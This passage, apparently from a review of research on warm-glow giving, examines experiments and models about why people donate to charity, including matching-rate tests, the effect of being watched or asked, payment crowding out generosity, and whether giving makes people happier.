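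A donor who isn't sure which charity works might spread her money to reduce risk, as an investor does. To separate this dislike of risk from warm glow, Null added a 20 per cent chance that a charity would not receive its matching funds, decided by a separate die roll for each charity. Donors who dislike risk should then divide their gifts more evenly, or accept a lower matching rate if it is guaranteed. Of the donors who had not moved everything to the charity with the highest matching rate, 29 showed signs of disliking risk. Null attributed the choices of the remaining 60, about two-thirds, to warm glow.

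This warm glow must differ from the one in Andreoni's model, where a donor's satisfaction depends on the total she gives. Dividing the same total differently among charities would not change that satisfaction, so even slight altruism would lead her to choose the charity with the highest rate. Null instead assumes that donors get a separate warm glow from each charity they support, and that it grows more slowly as the gift gets larger.

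The 60 donors may have had other reasons. More than 80 per cent of those who supported several charities had divided their gifts equally, perhaps as a rule of thumb or to treat the charities fairly, and they could not respond to risk by dividing more equally. The guarantee also cost 12.5 cents to avoid an expected loss of 10 cents, so people who only mildly disliked risk would have refused it. Donors who spread their money in case one of the charities is badly run may not much mind the risk of losing a match.

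Null repeated the experiment with 191 people from a student subject pool at Berkeley, who could keep the money for themselves. They gave less but divided their gifts in much the same way, and missed out on matching funds worth about 30 per cent of what they gave.

Another part of the experiment let donors restrict a gift to a particular programme. Total giving rose by 8 per cent, but more than half of those who gave more agreed to let the charity move their money to other programmes. If they had given more in order to control how the charity spent the money, they should have refused. They seem to have valued choosing a purpose even when the charity did not have to follow their choice.

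### Evidence that a charity works

Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested how donors respond to evidence about a charity's results, using a mailing from Freedom from Hunger to its previous donors. *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, a LessWrong post, quotes the two versions of the letter from one wave of the mailing. The usual version told the story of Rita, a woman with five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees, whom many lenders would have thought too poor to repay a loan. The other replaced a paragraph of this story with a statement that independent researchers had measured the charity's impact in a randomised evaluation, the method used to test medicines.

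On average, the scientific paragraph changed neither the chance of a gift nor its size. But *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Wood and Karlan, 2017) reports that previous large donors were more likely to give and gave more, while previous small donors were less likely to give. Wood and Karlan suggest that the large donors were altruists who welcomed the evidence, and that the small donors gave for warm glow and were put off by the analysis.

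Pure warm glow does not predict that small donors would give less after seeing the evidence, because someone who cares only about the size of her own gift should ignore it. Warm glow can explain the drop only if it also depends on feelings that statistics can spoil. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that the analytical message distracted people from the emotional one. But the letter with the evidence also contained less about Rita, so small donors may have given less because her story was shortened rather than because evidence was added. Testing a letter with both the full story and the evidence would separate these explanations.

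The size of a past gift is also a poor guide to motive. In the Pittsburgh experiment, students motivated purely by warm glow gave slightly more than pure altruists. A small donor could be an altruist with little money, or an altruist who had expected better results than a cautious mention of an evaluation suggested.

### Caring about the good one believes one has done

*A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus, 2020) models donors who want to believe they have done good. A man who sponsors a child abroad enjoys thinking of her at school, and he enjoys it just as much if she has dropped out and nobody tells him.

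In the model, the donor may receive some information before he gives and some afterwards. He cannot believe anything that the information rules out, but among the remaining possibilities he believes the one he likes best. He knows how likely he is to receive good or bad news, and takes this into account when deciding how much to give.

Suppose that each dollar does either 2 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and that giving d dollars reduces the donor's satisfaction by d²/2 units. If he expects to be able to believe that each dollar does g units of good, his best gift is g dollars. The table shows the results, with averages where the outcome depends on chance.

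| When he learns the truth | Gift | His satisfaction, less the cost | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $10 | 50 | 60 |
| Before giving | $10 or $2 | 26 | 52 |
| Only after giving | $6 | 18 | 36 |

The giver is happiest if he never learns the truth, because he can then believe that every dollar does 10 units of good. But if he will find out eventually, he would rather know before he gives, to avoid wasting money and being disappointed. An altruist who cared about the actual results would always welcome the news before giving, but would have no use for it once it was too late to act on.

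In this example, the recipients also do best when the donor is ignorant, because his optimism makes him generous. If he had several causes to choose from, his ignorance could hurt recipients, because he might pick an exciting project with a tiny chance of great success over a reliable one. Niehaus therefore concludes that more information can improve the choice of cause but still reduce the amount given.

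Charities face a similar choice about what to publish. A donor who cares how well off the recipients are would like to believe that his gift works, which makes him give more, and that the recipients are not in great need, which makes him give less. To raise as much as possible, a charity should therefore show him hungry children and say little about its results. A donor who gives out of guilt would like to believe that giving is useless, so the charity should publish evidence that it works.

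### Do donors avoid the truth?

Niehaus cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of American donors said they had compared the effectiveness of different charities. This is weak evidence that donors avoid information, because research takes time and a person giving $20 has little to gain from it. Krasteva and Yildirim (2011), in *(Un)Informed Charitable Giving*, show in a theoretical model that warm glow does not necessarily weaken a donor's incentive to become informed. They also find that a government grant can reduce gifts by discouraging donors from learning about the charity, whereas a matching grant encourages them to learn.

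In Null's experiment, donors could spend $5 of their gift to learn which of the three charities would receive $3 in matching funds per dollar. The other two would receive $1.50. A donor who gave $60 without knowing would raise $180 for the charities on average, including her own money. If she paid the $5 and gave the remaining $55 to the charity with the higher match, she would raise $220. Of the 140 people whose gifts were large enough to make the information worthwhile, only 58 bought it.

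Niehaus's donor would also refuse to buy the information if he never expected to learn the truth. He could give the whole $60 to one charity and believe that he had picked the right one, which would make his gift worth $240 in his mind. But many of Null's donors misjudged the offer. Null also gave most of them the same problem as an investment for their own profit, and 40 per cent of those who stood to gain still did not buy the information. Only 24 people bought it for themselves after declining it for the charities, and they provide the clearest evidence that some donors cared more about having given than about the result.

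In other experiments, people avoid information that might oblige them to be generous. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let dictators find out for free whether the option that paid them more would hurt the recipient, and many chose not to look. Ignorance gave them an excuse to keep more. The optimistic donor in the table instead avoids the truth to protect a pleasant belief about his own gift, and he gives more because he doesn't know.

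A better test of Niehaus's model is to promise some donors that they will learn the results later. The model predicts that this promise will make them keener to investigate beforehand. Niehaus cites a 2017 experiment by Jhunjhunwala as support, but he writes that expecting feedback reduced people's efforts to learn. That is the opposite of the prediction, so either he misdescribed the result or the experiment is evidence against his model.

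### What mistaken beliefs can explain

An altruist can also do little good because she is wrong about the facts. Wu, Owen and Videras (2011), in *More Information Is Not Always Better*, surveyed people about what they did for the environment and what they knew about it. People more often did the things they thought had a large impact, whether or not they were right. Wu and colleagues take this to show that warm glow depends on how effective people believe an action is. But an altruist with the same beliefs would do the same things, so the result is consistent with either motive.

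The mailing experiment has the same problem, because nobody knows what the donors believed about the charity before they opened the letter. Mistaken beliefs are a less likely explanation when researchers state the relevant facts. Null's donors saw the matching rates, and those who understood them and still divided their gifts must have cared about something besides the total benefit, or doubted that the rates measured it. Eckel and colleagues' participants were told how much they and the charity had. If they understood both figures, pure altruism cannot explain why the description of the tax mattered, though a belief about fair shares could.

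Volunteering is harder to classify. Suppose a lawyer who takes home $90 an hour spends three hours serving soup, and the kitchen could hire someone to do this for $15 an hour. If she worked those three hours at her job and donated the $270, the kitchen could pay for 18 hours of help. Lilley and Slonim (2014), in *The price of warm glow*, call this preference for giving time the "volunteering puzzle". They explain it with a model in which giving time and giving money can produce different amounts of warm glow, and their experiment supports the model. The lawyer serves soup if doing so gives her enough extra warm glow to make up for the kitchen's loss of 15 hours of help.

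She may also be unable to get three more hours of paid work, or she may enjoy the company at the kitchen. If she has never done the calculation, she could be a pure altruist with a mistaken belief. Showing her the figures would test this, because a pure altruist who could earn the extra money would switch to donating it.

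## Separating private satisfaction from being seen and being asked

In Andreoni's model, the term for one's own gift covers any reason for wanting to give it oneself. A woman who gives $20 may like to think of herself as generous, or she may want other people to think so. She may have given only because someone asked and she couldn't face saying no. Crowd-out and fixed-receipt experiments cannot separate these motives. In other experiments, researchers try to separate them by changing who can see the gift, whether she can take it back, and whether she can avoid the request.

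### Prestige

In 1998 William Harbaugh modelled donors who care about prestige as well as private warm glow. Their warm glow depends on how much they give, while their prestige depends on what the charity publishes about the gift. The published amount can differ from the actual gift when a charity lists donors by ranges of gift size.

Suppose a theatre prints its donors' names under "$100 to $499" and "$500 to $999". Readers can see each donor's bracket but not the exact gift. A man who would otherwise give $450 has a reason to add $50, and a man who would otherwise give $600 can save $100 without losing any prestige. Gifts should therefore cluster at the bottom of each bracket. People also like round numbers, so a cluster at $500 proves little by itself. A better test is to move the boundary to $600 and see whether the cluster moves too, since private warm glow gives donors no reason to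 follow the boundary.

### Eyes on the screen

Giving can only bring prestige if someone sees it, so Grossman and Levy compared gifts made with and without a simulated audience. The charity received a fixed amount regardless of what participants gave, which removed altruism as a motive. The 960 online participants each had $2. One group saw a grey circle on the screen while deciding how much to give. Another saw a looped video of a real pair of eyes looking at them and down towards the keyboard. A third group saw the eyes but could switch them off before deciding.

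| | Grey circle | Eyes | Eyes with an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 309 | 314 | 337 |
| Gave something | 51.8% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| Average gift | 25¢ | 33¢ | 34¢ |

The average gift was about a third higher with the eyes (one-sided p = 0.007 for the two groups combined), but the share of people who gave was not significantly higher. Grossman and Levy conclude that self-image leads people to give and an audience leads them to give more.

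The evidence that an audience creates no new givers is weaker than the evidence for the second half of this conclusion. When the two groups that saw the eyes are combined, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the share who gave runs from 1 percentage point lower to 12 points higher. A larger share of people giving also accounted for about a third of the extra 8 cents in the second group.

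Of the people who had the off switch, 59 per cent used it, yet they gave 33 cents on average, compared with 34 cents among those who left the eyes on. Grossman and Levy think the feeling of being watched outlasted the video. The eyes may instead have raised gifts in some other way, perhaps by making the request seem more personal. The comparison can't settle this, because participants chose whether to use the switch.

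Grossman and Levy attribute the 25 cents given without the eyes to self-image, since an anonymous online worker has no reputation to protect. But they infer this by elimination, and a wish to obey the researchers or save them money would also remain without an audience. The 8 cents may understate the effect of social image, because participants knew that the eyes didn't belong to anyone who could identify them.

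The results of other studies of observation differ. Grossman and Levy cite an analysis of seven experiments in which still pictures of eyes made people more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift, the reverse of their own result. Later reviews found no reliable increase in generosity. In *Green when seen?*, a 2020 registered report, participants could donate up to €2 to an organisation that offsets carbon emissions. Those with an observer gave 51 cents on average, and the others gave 52. The recipient may matter too. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) reports that imagining a pair of eyes raised people's intended gifts to charities but not to anonymous strangers.

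### Taking a gift back

People can also give to reassure themselves, even when nobody is watching. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2013) tested for this motive in *Experimental evidence of self-image concerns as motivation for giving*. As in their fixed-receipt experiment, participants divided £10 three times, and a random draw selected one decision. The researchers then told participants which decision had been selected and offered them the full £10 instead. Almost a quarter accepted, including around a third of those who would otherwise have made a gift.

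An altruist has no reason to withdraw, because the draw makes the cost and the benefit of his gift certain at the same time. But suppose a man doesn't care about the charity and gets a feeling worth £2 to him from deciding to give £3. Before the draw, the gift has an expected cost of only £1, so he makes it. Once he knows it will cost him £3, he takes it back.

Tonin and Vlassopoulos attribute the withdrawals partly to this rise in cost and partly to satiation, which they think also made gifts fall from one decision to the next. The example suggests that the rise in cost alone could lead to a withdrawal, even if taking the money back makes the man think less of himself.

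The withdrawals suggest that altruism wasn't the only motive for those gifts, but they don't prove that self-image was the other one. Some people may have chosen hastily and welcomed the chance to change their minds. Others may have given because the form made giving seem expected, and then taken the new offer as permission to keep the money. About two-thirds of givers didn't withdraw their gifts, which either altruism or a more durable self-image could explain.

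How much people must give to feel generous may depend on what they think is normal. Drouvelis and Marx (2020), in *Dimensions of donation preferences*, paid people for arithmetic and word puzzles and then let them donate privately to a local children's hospice. Participants gave more when others in the room, or people in earlier sessions, had given more. They did not respond to a gift from an anonymous donor, or to extra gifts that others made because of a bonus from the researchers.

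An altruist who thought the hospice needed her money less would have given less in all these cases. If she had ignored such small sums, her gift would not have risen. Drouvelis and Marx conclude that their participants gave for the warm glow of following a norm, and used other people's ordinary gifts to work out what that norm was. Sugden's principle of reciprocity is a less likely explanation, since few participants can have expected to benefit from a children's hospice.

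### Who wants the choice?

Someone may follow a norm gladly or resent having to follow it, and her gift can be the same size either way. Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, separate these cases by asking which sets of options, or menus, a person would like to face. For a giver with warm glow, they write the value of a menu A as

V(A) = the highest value of U(x, m − x₁) among the options x in A

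Here x lists what everyone gets, x₁ is what she keeps, and m is the most she could have kept, so m − x₁ is what she gives up by choice. If she could have kept her whole income, this difference is her gift, and she chooses as Andreoni's model predicts. If the menu has only one option, she gives up nothing by choice and gets no warm glow. A pure altruist is a special case, for whom the difference doesn't matter.

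Three hypothetical women each give $20 when they have the choice. The first is a pure altruist who values the good her gift does at $23. The second values it at $15 and gets warm glow worth $8 from giving freely. The third also values it at $15, gets no warm glow, and would feel guilt worth $8 if she refused. The table shows how much better or worse off each is than if she had never had the chance to give.

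| Giver | May give $20 or keep it | Must give $20 | Cannot give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | +$3 | +$3 | $0 |
| Giver with warm glow | +$3 | −$5 | $0 |
| Reluctant giver | −$5 | −$5 | $0 |

The woman with warm glow values the option to keep her money, even though she doesn't use it, because having that option makes giving satisfying. The reluctant giver gains nothing from it because guilt stops her from using it. She would most like to have no option to give, which in practice means never being asked, because then she could keep her money with a clear conscience.

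If people avoid being asked to give, that is therefore evidence against pleasure as their motive for giving. Someone who is better off overall for giving has no reason to pay to escape a request. Dana, Cain and Dawes tested this in 2006 by letting dictators, who had $10 to divide with a recipient, leave with $9 before the recipient heard about the game. Many left, although they could have stayed and kept the full $10 if they wanted only money, or given some away if they enjoyed giving. Those who paid a dollar to leave wanted to avoid both giving and refusing.

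### A warning before the doorbell

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, ran this test at people's homes. Between April and October 2008, their solicitors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for a hazard research centre in North Carolina that few residents knew. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

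Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The share was 9 per cent lower with the plain flyer and 23 per cent lower with the flyer with the box, counting households that ticked the box as not opening. About 12 per cent of households that got the box ticked it.

These figures show that people avoided the visit, but many of them might have given nothing anyway, so evidence about givers has to come from the fall in gifts. The plain flyer did not reduce giving. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 per cent for the hospital, from 7 per cent, and by 40 per cent for the hazard centre, from 5 per cent. The whole fall came from gifts of $10 or less. Larger gifts rose slightly, though not significantly.

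In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, refusing a solicitor face to face causes discomfort, which shrinks as the gift grows and disappears at some acceptable amount. They estimate that the discomfort of giving nothing is equivalent to losing about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the hazard centre. Suppose that the acceptable gift is $10 and that a woman values each dollar the hospital gets at 70 cents. Giving $10 leaves her $3 worse off, but refusing leaves her $3.80 worse off, so she gives the full $10 even though she would rather not have been asked.

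The researchers estimate that half of all donors were in her position, and that a visit for the hospital left the average household $1.10 worse off, compared with 44 cents for the hazard centre. To put these losses in dollars, they offered other households up to $10 to answer a survey at the door and measured how readily people changed their plans for the money.

The main alternative explanation is that people dislike spending time with solicitors. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted to give but not to talk could have sent a cheque or donated online, and only one household in the experiment did. This reply is weaker for small gifts, which are the ones that disappeared. A man who would get slightly more than $5 of satisfaction from giving $5 might not bother to answer the door or find a stamp. Even if he felt no pressure, he would give if he had already opened the door,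 and tick the box if he could.

Door-to-door appeals also bring in only a small part of what people give. In a survey by DellaVigna and colleagues, people reported giving an average of $26 a year at the door, out of roughly $500 across all kinds of appeal, counting at most $1,000 per person for each kind. In a summary for their publisher, the researchers suggest that social pressure also matters in phone appeals and charity auctions, but probably less in appeals by post.

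### Two doors and a bell

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) measured whether shoppers avoided being asked to give at a supermarket near Boston, over four weekdays before Christmas 2009. Bell ringers for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, stood outside one or both of the main doors. In some periods they rang the bell without speaking or making eye contact. In others they looked at each shopper and said, "Merry Christmas. Please give today."

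| Bell ringers | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes | People counted through the main doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 7.4 | $30 | 4,847 |
| Both doors, silent | 12.4 | $63 | 4,682 |
| One door, speaking | 11.5 | $51 | 4,049 |
| Both doors, speaking | 19.0 | $91 | 4,084 |

The spoken request increased the number of givers by more than half, but it also drove people away. When only one main door had a bell ringer and the ringer spoke, traffic through that door fell by almost a third. Traffic through the other main door hardly changed, so the missing shoppers had apparently used a third entrance around the corner, beside the recycling area.

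The researchers had not realised that shoppers could use that entrance, and nobody was counting there. They returned in 2013 and counted traffic at the same hours on the same weekdays, without bell ringers. The totals for the main doors were nearly constant, so the speaking periods probably had not just fallen at quiet times. A later experiment with a similar design also found avoidance.

It is less clear that the people who avoided the bell ringer would have given. The study's counts work out to about 11 gifts per 100 passings when one bell ringer spoke and about 7 when both did. The lower rate with two would be expected if many of the people who walked round a single bell ringer were planning to refuse. Some givers may also have sought out the single bell ringer, since adding a second raised the number of givers by only about two-thirds instead of doubling it.

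Andreoni and colleagues argue that avoiding a request to give can be consistent with warm glow. They compare a shopper to someone on a diet who stays away from chocolate cake because she knows she would enjoy it. A direct request arouses the shopper's empathy, which makes giving satisfying and makes her feel guilty if she refuses. While still in her car, she would rather keep her money for other things, so she chooses the door where nobody will ask her to give.

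They also argue that concern for image cannot explain the power of the spoken request, because a shopper can look just as generous by giving to a bell ringer who says nothing. But she looks meaner if she refuses a spoken request, because she can't easily excuse herself by saying she didn't notice. They acknowledge that DellaVigna and colleagues' model of pressure also fits their results if a spoken request exerts more pressure.

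If the comparison with cake is right, avoidance shows that people did not plan to seek the pleasure of giving, but not whether those who gave enjoyed it. Finding that out requires measuring how they felt.

### Paying people to do good

If warm glow comes from giving something up freely, paying people to give may spoil it, because the reward makes giving less of a sacrifice. Evren and Minardi's model implies that a fine for selfish behaviour, such as not voting, has the same effect. The fine reduces what a person could have kept by acting selfishly, so they sacrifice less by doing the right thing.

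A reward can reduce warm glow without backfiring. The woman in the earlier table values the good done by her $20 at $15 and gets $8 of warm glow. If a $10 reward halves her warm glow, she is still $9 better off giving. But if a $4 reward made the gift feel like a transaction and destroyed all her warm glow, she would be $1 worse off giving and would stop.

Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, designed a test in which the reward could not directly affect the gifts they were studying. In 104 villages in northern Senegal, 2,058 people each made two donations to a local mosque, school or health facility. In the unpaid version, participants had 1,200 CFA francs, about half a day's farm wage. In the paid version, they had 1,000 francs and earned a 200-franc bonus if they gave at least 200. In both versions, someone who gave 500 francs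 therefore kept 700, and each franc given above 200 cost the giver a full franc.

The 1,792 people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the unpaid version gave 441 on average. In the paid version, the same people gave 386, or 13 per cent less. Lancker and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the warm glow from each additional franc, including francs it didn't reward. If the bonus had only stopped the first 200 francs from feeling like a gift, and each additional franc brings less warm glow than the last, people would have given more to make up for the loss.

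The order of the two versions matters a great deal, however. Among those who made the unpaid decision first, the average gift fell from 480 francs to 380 when the bonus was added. Among those who made the paid decision first, the average was 476 francs with the bonus and 464 without. First decisions, which no earlier choice could have influenced, therefore averaged almost the same with the bonus (476 francs) as without it (480).

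Lancker and colleagues suggest that a payment spoils warm glow mainly for people who have already given without being paid. But those people's starting money also dropped from 1,200 francs to 1,000, and they may have given less because they felt poorer. To check this, researchers could give another group 1,000 francs plus 200 that did not depend on giving.

The most generous participants reduced their gifts most, which the researchers attribute to stronger warm glow. Part of this is probably chance, since people who happen to give an unusually large amount once tend to give less the next time. The pattern was about equally strong in both orders, although gifts fell overall in only one.

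People can also give by accepting physical discomfort instead of parting with money. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people at Johns Hopkins University whether they would accept electric shocks in return for donations to a charity of their choice. The researchers first adjusted the shocks to each person's tolerance. Each participant then considered 210 offers, with up to $20 for the charity. Participants were offered no money for themselves in one phase and between $0 and $10 in the other.

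Larger payments made people more willing to accept a shock, but less responsive to how much the charity would get. Steward and colleagues interpret this as payment weakening the charitable motive, but it could also happen if payment left people's motives intact. Someone who would already take a shock for $10 will accept whether the charity gets $8 or $20. Participants accepted about 81 per cent of the offers that included any money, so in many choices a larger donation had little room to increase acceptance. Responding to the charity's share is also a sign of altruism, so a weaker response would not show that payment had reduced the warm glow of bearing the shock oneself.

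The offers with no personal payment are more informative because they were identical in the two phases. Participants generally accepted them less often in the phase where other offers included pay. Money received cannot explain the difference, because these offers paid them nothing. Participants may have seen the shocks as work that deserved a wage, or an unpaid offer may have seemed worse when compared with one that paid $10.

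## Testing whether giving feels good and whether the feeling drives the gift

A positive warm-glow weight means only that a person chooses as if her own gift mattered to her. Many people also take "warm glow" to mean that giving brings pleasure and that people give in order to get that pleasure. *Is the warm glow actually warm?* (Bianchi, Cova and Tieffenbach, 2023) separates these two claims, and Andreoni's model requires neither.

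Studies of choices cannot establish that giving is pleasant. A woman who sends money to her old school every year because she promised her father she would may choose exactly as the warm-glow model predicts and take no pleasure in it. Nor can studies of pleasure establish why people give. A man who pulls a stranger's child out of a canal may feel elated afterwards, but he did not jump in to feel elated. People can also give because they expect to feel good and then not feel good, just as they go to parties they turn out not to enjoy.

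### Compulsory and voluntary gifts in a brain scanner

Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, scanned the brains of 19 women for signs of pleasure from giving. Each woman had $100 and lay in the scanner while a screen showed her a series of changes to her own account and that of a local food bank. Half were compulsory, like a tax, and she only had to acknowledge them. She could accept or reject the others. After each one, she rated her satisfaction on a four-point scale. At the end, the researchers carried out one compulsory and one voluntary transfer, drawn at random.

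Harbaugh and colleagues focused on brain areas, chiefly the ventral striatum, that respond to rewards such as money and food. These areas became more active when a woman gained money, and also when the food bank gained money through a compulsory transfer. The ten women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own agreed to give 58 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the other nine. Because nobody had chosen the transfers, the researchers count the responses to the food bank's gains as evidence of pure altruism.

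To test for warm glow, the researchers compared voluntary transfers with compulsory ones. Satisfaction was about 10 per cent higher when the women had a choice, and several reward areas of the brain were more active. Some of this difference could reflect the money the women kept by refusing, since they rejected 55 per cent of the transfers that would have cost them money and helped the food bank. But after the researchers adjusted for the money, the difference remained in two of the brain areas. It also remained in the satisfaction ratings, although the evidence was clear only for transfers that involved a trade-off between the woman's money and the food bank's.

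The adjustment leaves two other explanations open. The voluntary average includes refusals as well as gifts, so part of the extra satisfaction may be relief at having said no. Comparing only accepted transfers with compulsory ones would not solve this, because the women presumably accepted the transfers they liked best. Harbaugh and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the brain's reward areas respond more when a person's own action produces the reward, so the women may have enjoyed choosing, whatever they chose.

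Activity in a reward area also doesn't necessarily mean pleasure. The ventral striatum responds when people expect money as well as when they unexpectedly receive it, and people can want something without enjoying it. Here, the satisfaction ratings make pleasure the natural interpretation. The scans add a measure of how much each woman valued the food bank's gain that did not depend on what she chose or said. This measure predicted who gave, though 19 people are too few to show how strong the relationship is. It cannot show whether the women gave in order to feel good, because a woman who cares about hungry people would give to the food bank and be glad to see it gain, even if feeling glad was never her aim.

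The compulsory transfers are also relevant to Eckel and colleagues' experiment, in which a payment described as a tax crowded out gifts almost completely. Warm glow can explain that result only if paying a tax is nearly as satisfying as giving. The scans show a response to tax-like payments, but they don't show whether the women were pleased to have paid or pleased that the food bank had the money.

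### Does spending on others make people happier?

Psychologists have mostly asked people how they feel. In an experiment reported in *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness* (Dunn, Aknin and Norton, 2008), 46 people rated their happiness in the morning and received an envelope containing $5 or $20. The researchers gave them until five o'clock to spend it, telling some to spend it on themselves and the others to spend it on a gift for someone else or a donation. That evening, those who had spent it on others were happier by about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. The amount in the envelope had no detectable effect.

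With so few people, the result was fragile (p = 0.042). Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the experiment with 133 students, who each had $10. On the original measure, which combined overall happiness with ten positive feelings such as being alert or inspired, people who had spent the money on others scored slightly but not significantly lower. When asked how happy they felt immediately after spending the money, those who had spent it on others scored higher. Kim and colleagues estimate that the original experiment had less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a size consistent with their own data.

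All three original researchers took part in a much larger replication, *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020). Students who bought something for a stranger in need were happier than those who bought something for themselves. In two further experiments, adults recalled a time they had spent money on themselves or on someone else instead of buying anything, and the effect was small or absent.

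| Experiment | People | Happiness after spending on others, compared with spending on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | 46 | Higher by about 0.6 standard deviations |
| Kim and colleagues, original measure | 133 | Slightly lower, not significant (p = 0.56) |
| Kim and colleagues, feeling just after spending | 133 | Higher by about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.025) |
| 2020 replication, actual purchase | 712 | Higher |
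| 2020 replication, memory | 1,950 | No higher |
| 2020 replication, memory, more engaging task | 5,199 | Higher, but by a small amount |

Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues (2025), in *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*, found a small, consistent gain in happiness from giving in two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. But most of those studies were too small to be reliable. Researchers registered an analysis plan in advance for only 19 of 71 experiments, and about half of those 19 had enough participants.

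The happiness gained from giving may not last. In *Delayed negative effects of prosocial spending on happiness*, Falk and Graeber (2020) had participants choose between lotteries that would either trigger a €350 donation, enough to save one life on average, or pay the participant €100. A month later, participants whose draw triggered the donation were less happy than those who received the money. But those who received the money were €100 richer, and the draw determined who was in each group, so the comparison reflects the effect of a gift's outcome more than the effect of the act of giving.

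Most of these experiments share a limitation as tests of warm glow. Dunn and colleagues told participants whom to spend the money on, so the participants did not decide to be generous. They gave up nothing they could have kept, and many probably enjoyed the recipient's thanks or company. *The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable*, a review of 15 preregistered experiments, concludes that people are most likely to benefit when they have some choice about giving and can see what difference it makes. The first condition suggests that people enjoy the act of giving, and the second that they also enjoy its result.

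An experiment with toddlers comes closer to separating the two. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, gave 134 children aged about 16 to 24 months some crackers and introduced them to a toy monkey that "ate" crackers with noises of delight. Observers who saw only the children's faces rated their happiness from 1 to 7:

| What happened | Average rating |
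|---|---|
| Child received crackers | 4.32 |
| Child gave herself a cracker when asked | 4.21 |
| Child watched the researcher feed the monkey | 4.94 |
| Child fed the monkey the researcher's cracker | 5.16 |
| Child fed the monkey her own cracker | 5.07 |

Children were much happier feeding the monkey than receiving crackers, but about three-quarters of this difference also appeared when they only watched the monkey being fed. The remaining difference, 0.22 points when they gave the researcher's cracker, could be warm glow. Children were no happier giving up their own crackers than giving away the researcher's, so sacrifice does not seem to have been the source of the pleasure. The pleasure of watching may not have been altruistic, since the children could have simply found it entertaining when the monkey said "yum".

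### Is the glow warm?

Bianchi and colleagues studied what the pleasure of giving feels like. In their first study, 261 people recalled a donation they had made, and 88.5 per cent said they had felt better than neutral afterwards. The more pleasant the memory, the more people reported bodily feelings such as warmth in the chest. But ratings of these feelings averaged only 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the "warm" category also included smiling, laughing and relaxed muscles. The pleasure therefore seems more like ordinary happiness, which often feels warm, than a sensation specific to giving.

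The second study used real money. Each of 485 people decided whether to keep a possible £1 bonus or give it to charity, and a lottery then determined whether there would be a bonus. The table shows the participants' average score for pleasure and gratification.

| Decision | Bonus paid | No bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to charity | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Keep it | 3.70 | 2.58 |

Among those who won nothing, people who had decided to give felt better than people who had decided to keep the money, although neither decision had any effect. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that people enjoy having been generous even when no one benefits. But participants chose whether to give, so the givers may have been more cheerful to begin with, or less disappointed at losing a pound they would have given away anyway. The difference between the two columns is better evidence, because chance alone decided which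 column each person was in. Donors felt better when the charity received the money, so at least part of their pleasure depended on the result.

Joy, contentment and pride predicted how pleasant giving felt, but compassion, tenderness and being moved best predicted who gave. Bianchi and colleagues compare this to escaping from danger, where fear makes a person run and relief comes afterwards as a reward. If giving works the same way, compassion moves people to give and happiness follows. However, participants reported all these feelings after they had decided, and giving to a homeless shelter may itself make someone feel more compassionate.

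### Telling donors that giving feels good

If people give for the pleasure of it, reminding them of that pleasure should increase gifts. Alaskans receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, and the Pick.Click.Give programme lets them donate part of it when they apply. In *An Experimental Test of Fundraising Appeals Targeting Donor and Recipient Benefits*, List, Murphy and colleagues (2021) used the programme for an experiment with 540,000 people. Some received an appeal that emphasised how giving would benefit them, others received one about how it would benefit recipients, and a control group received neither.

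People who received the appeal to their own benefit were 6.6 per cent more likely to give than the control group and gave 23 per cent more. The 2019 working paper had reported increases of 4.5 and 20 per cent. The appeal about recipients had no statistically significant effect on average donations. The appeal to donors' own benefit still had some effect the following year.

This is the best evidence that expected pleasure can increase giving, because the gifts were real and the sample was very large. It does not show that Alaskans cared little about recipients. People already know that charities help others, so an appeal that repeats this may change nothing, even among pure altruists. The prospect of feeling good may be a less familiar message, or just a more striking one. The experiment also measured how gifts responded to a reminder, not how much of the usual gift comes from a wish for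 pleasure.

It is also unclear whether people expect giving to make them happier than keeping the money. When Dunn and colleagues described their experiment to 109 other students, 69 expected to be happier spending the money on themselves. The researchers suggest that people give too little because they underestimate how good it feels. If so, those who do give probably don't do it mainly for the pleasure, because they expect more from keeping the money. Students in Kim and colleagues' study predicted their feelings more accurately. From the averages they report, students about to spend on someone else predicted a happiness of 4.26 out of 5, and those about to spend on themselves predicted 3.94. The gap was almost exactly the same in the happiness they later reported. But each student predicted only for her assigned task, so she did not have to compare the two, as a person deciding whether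 to give must.

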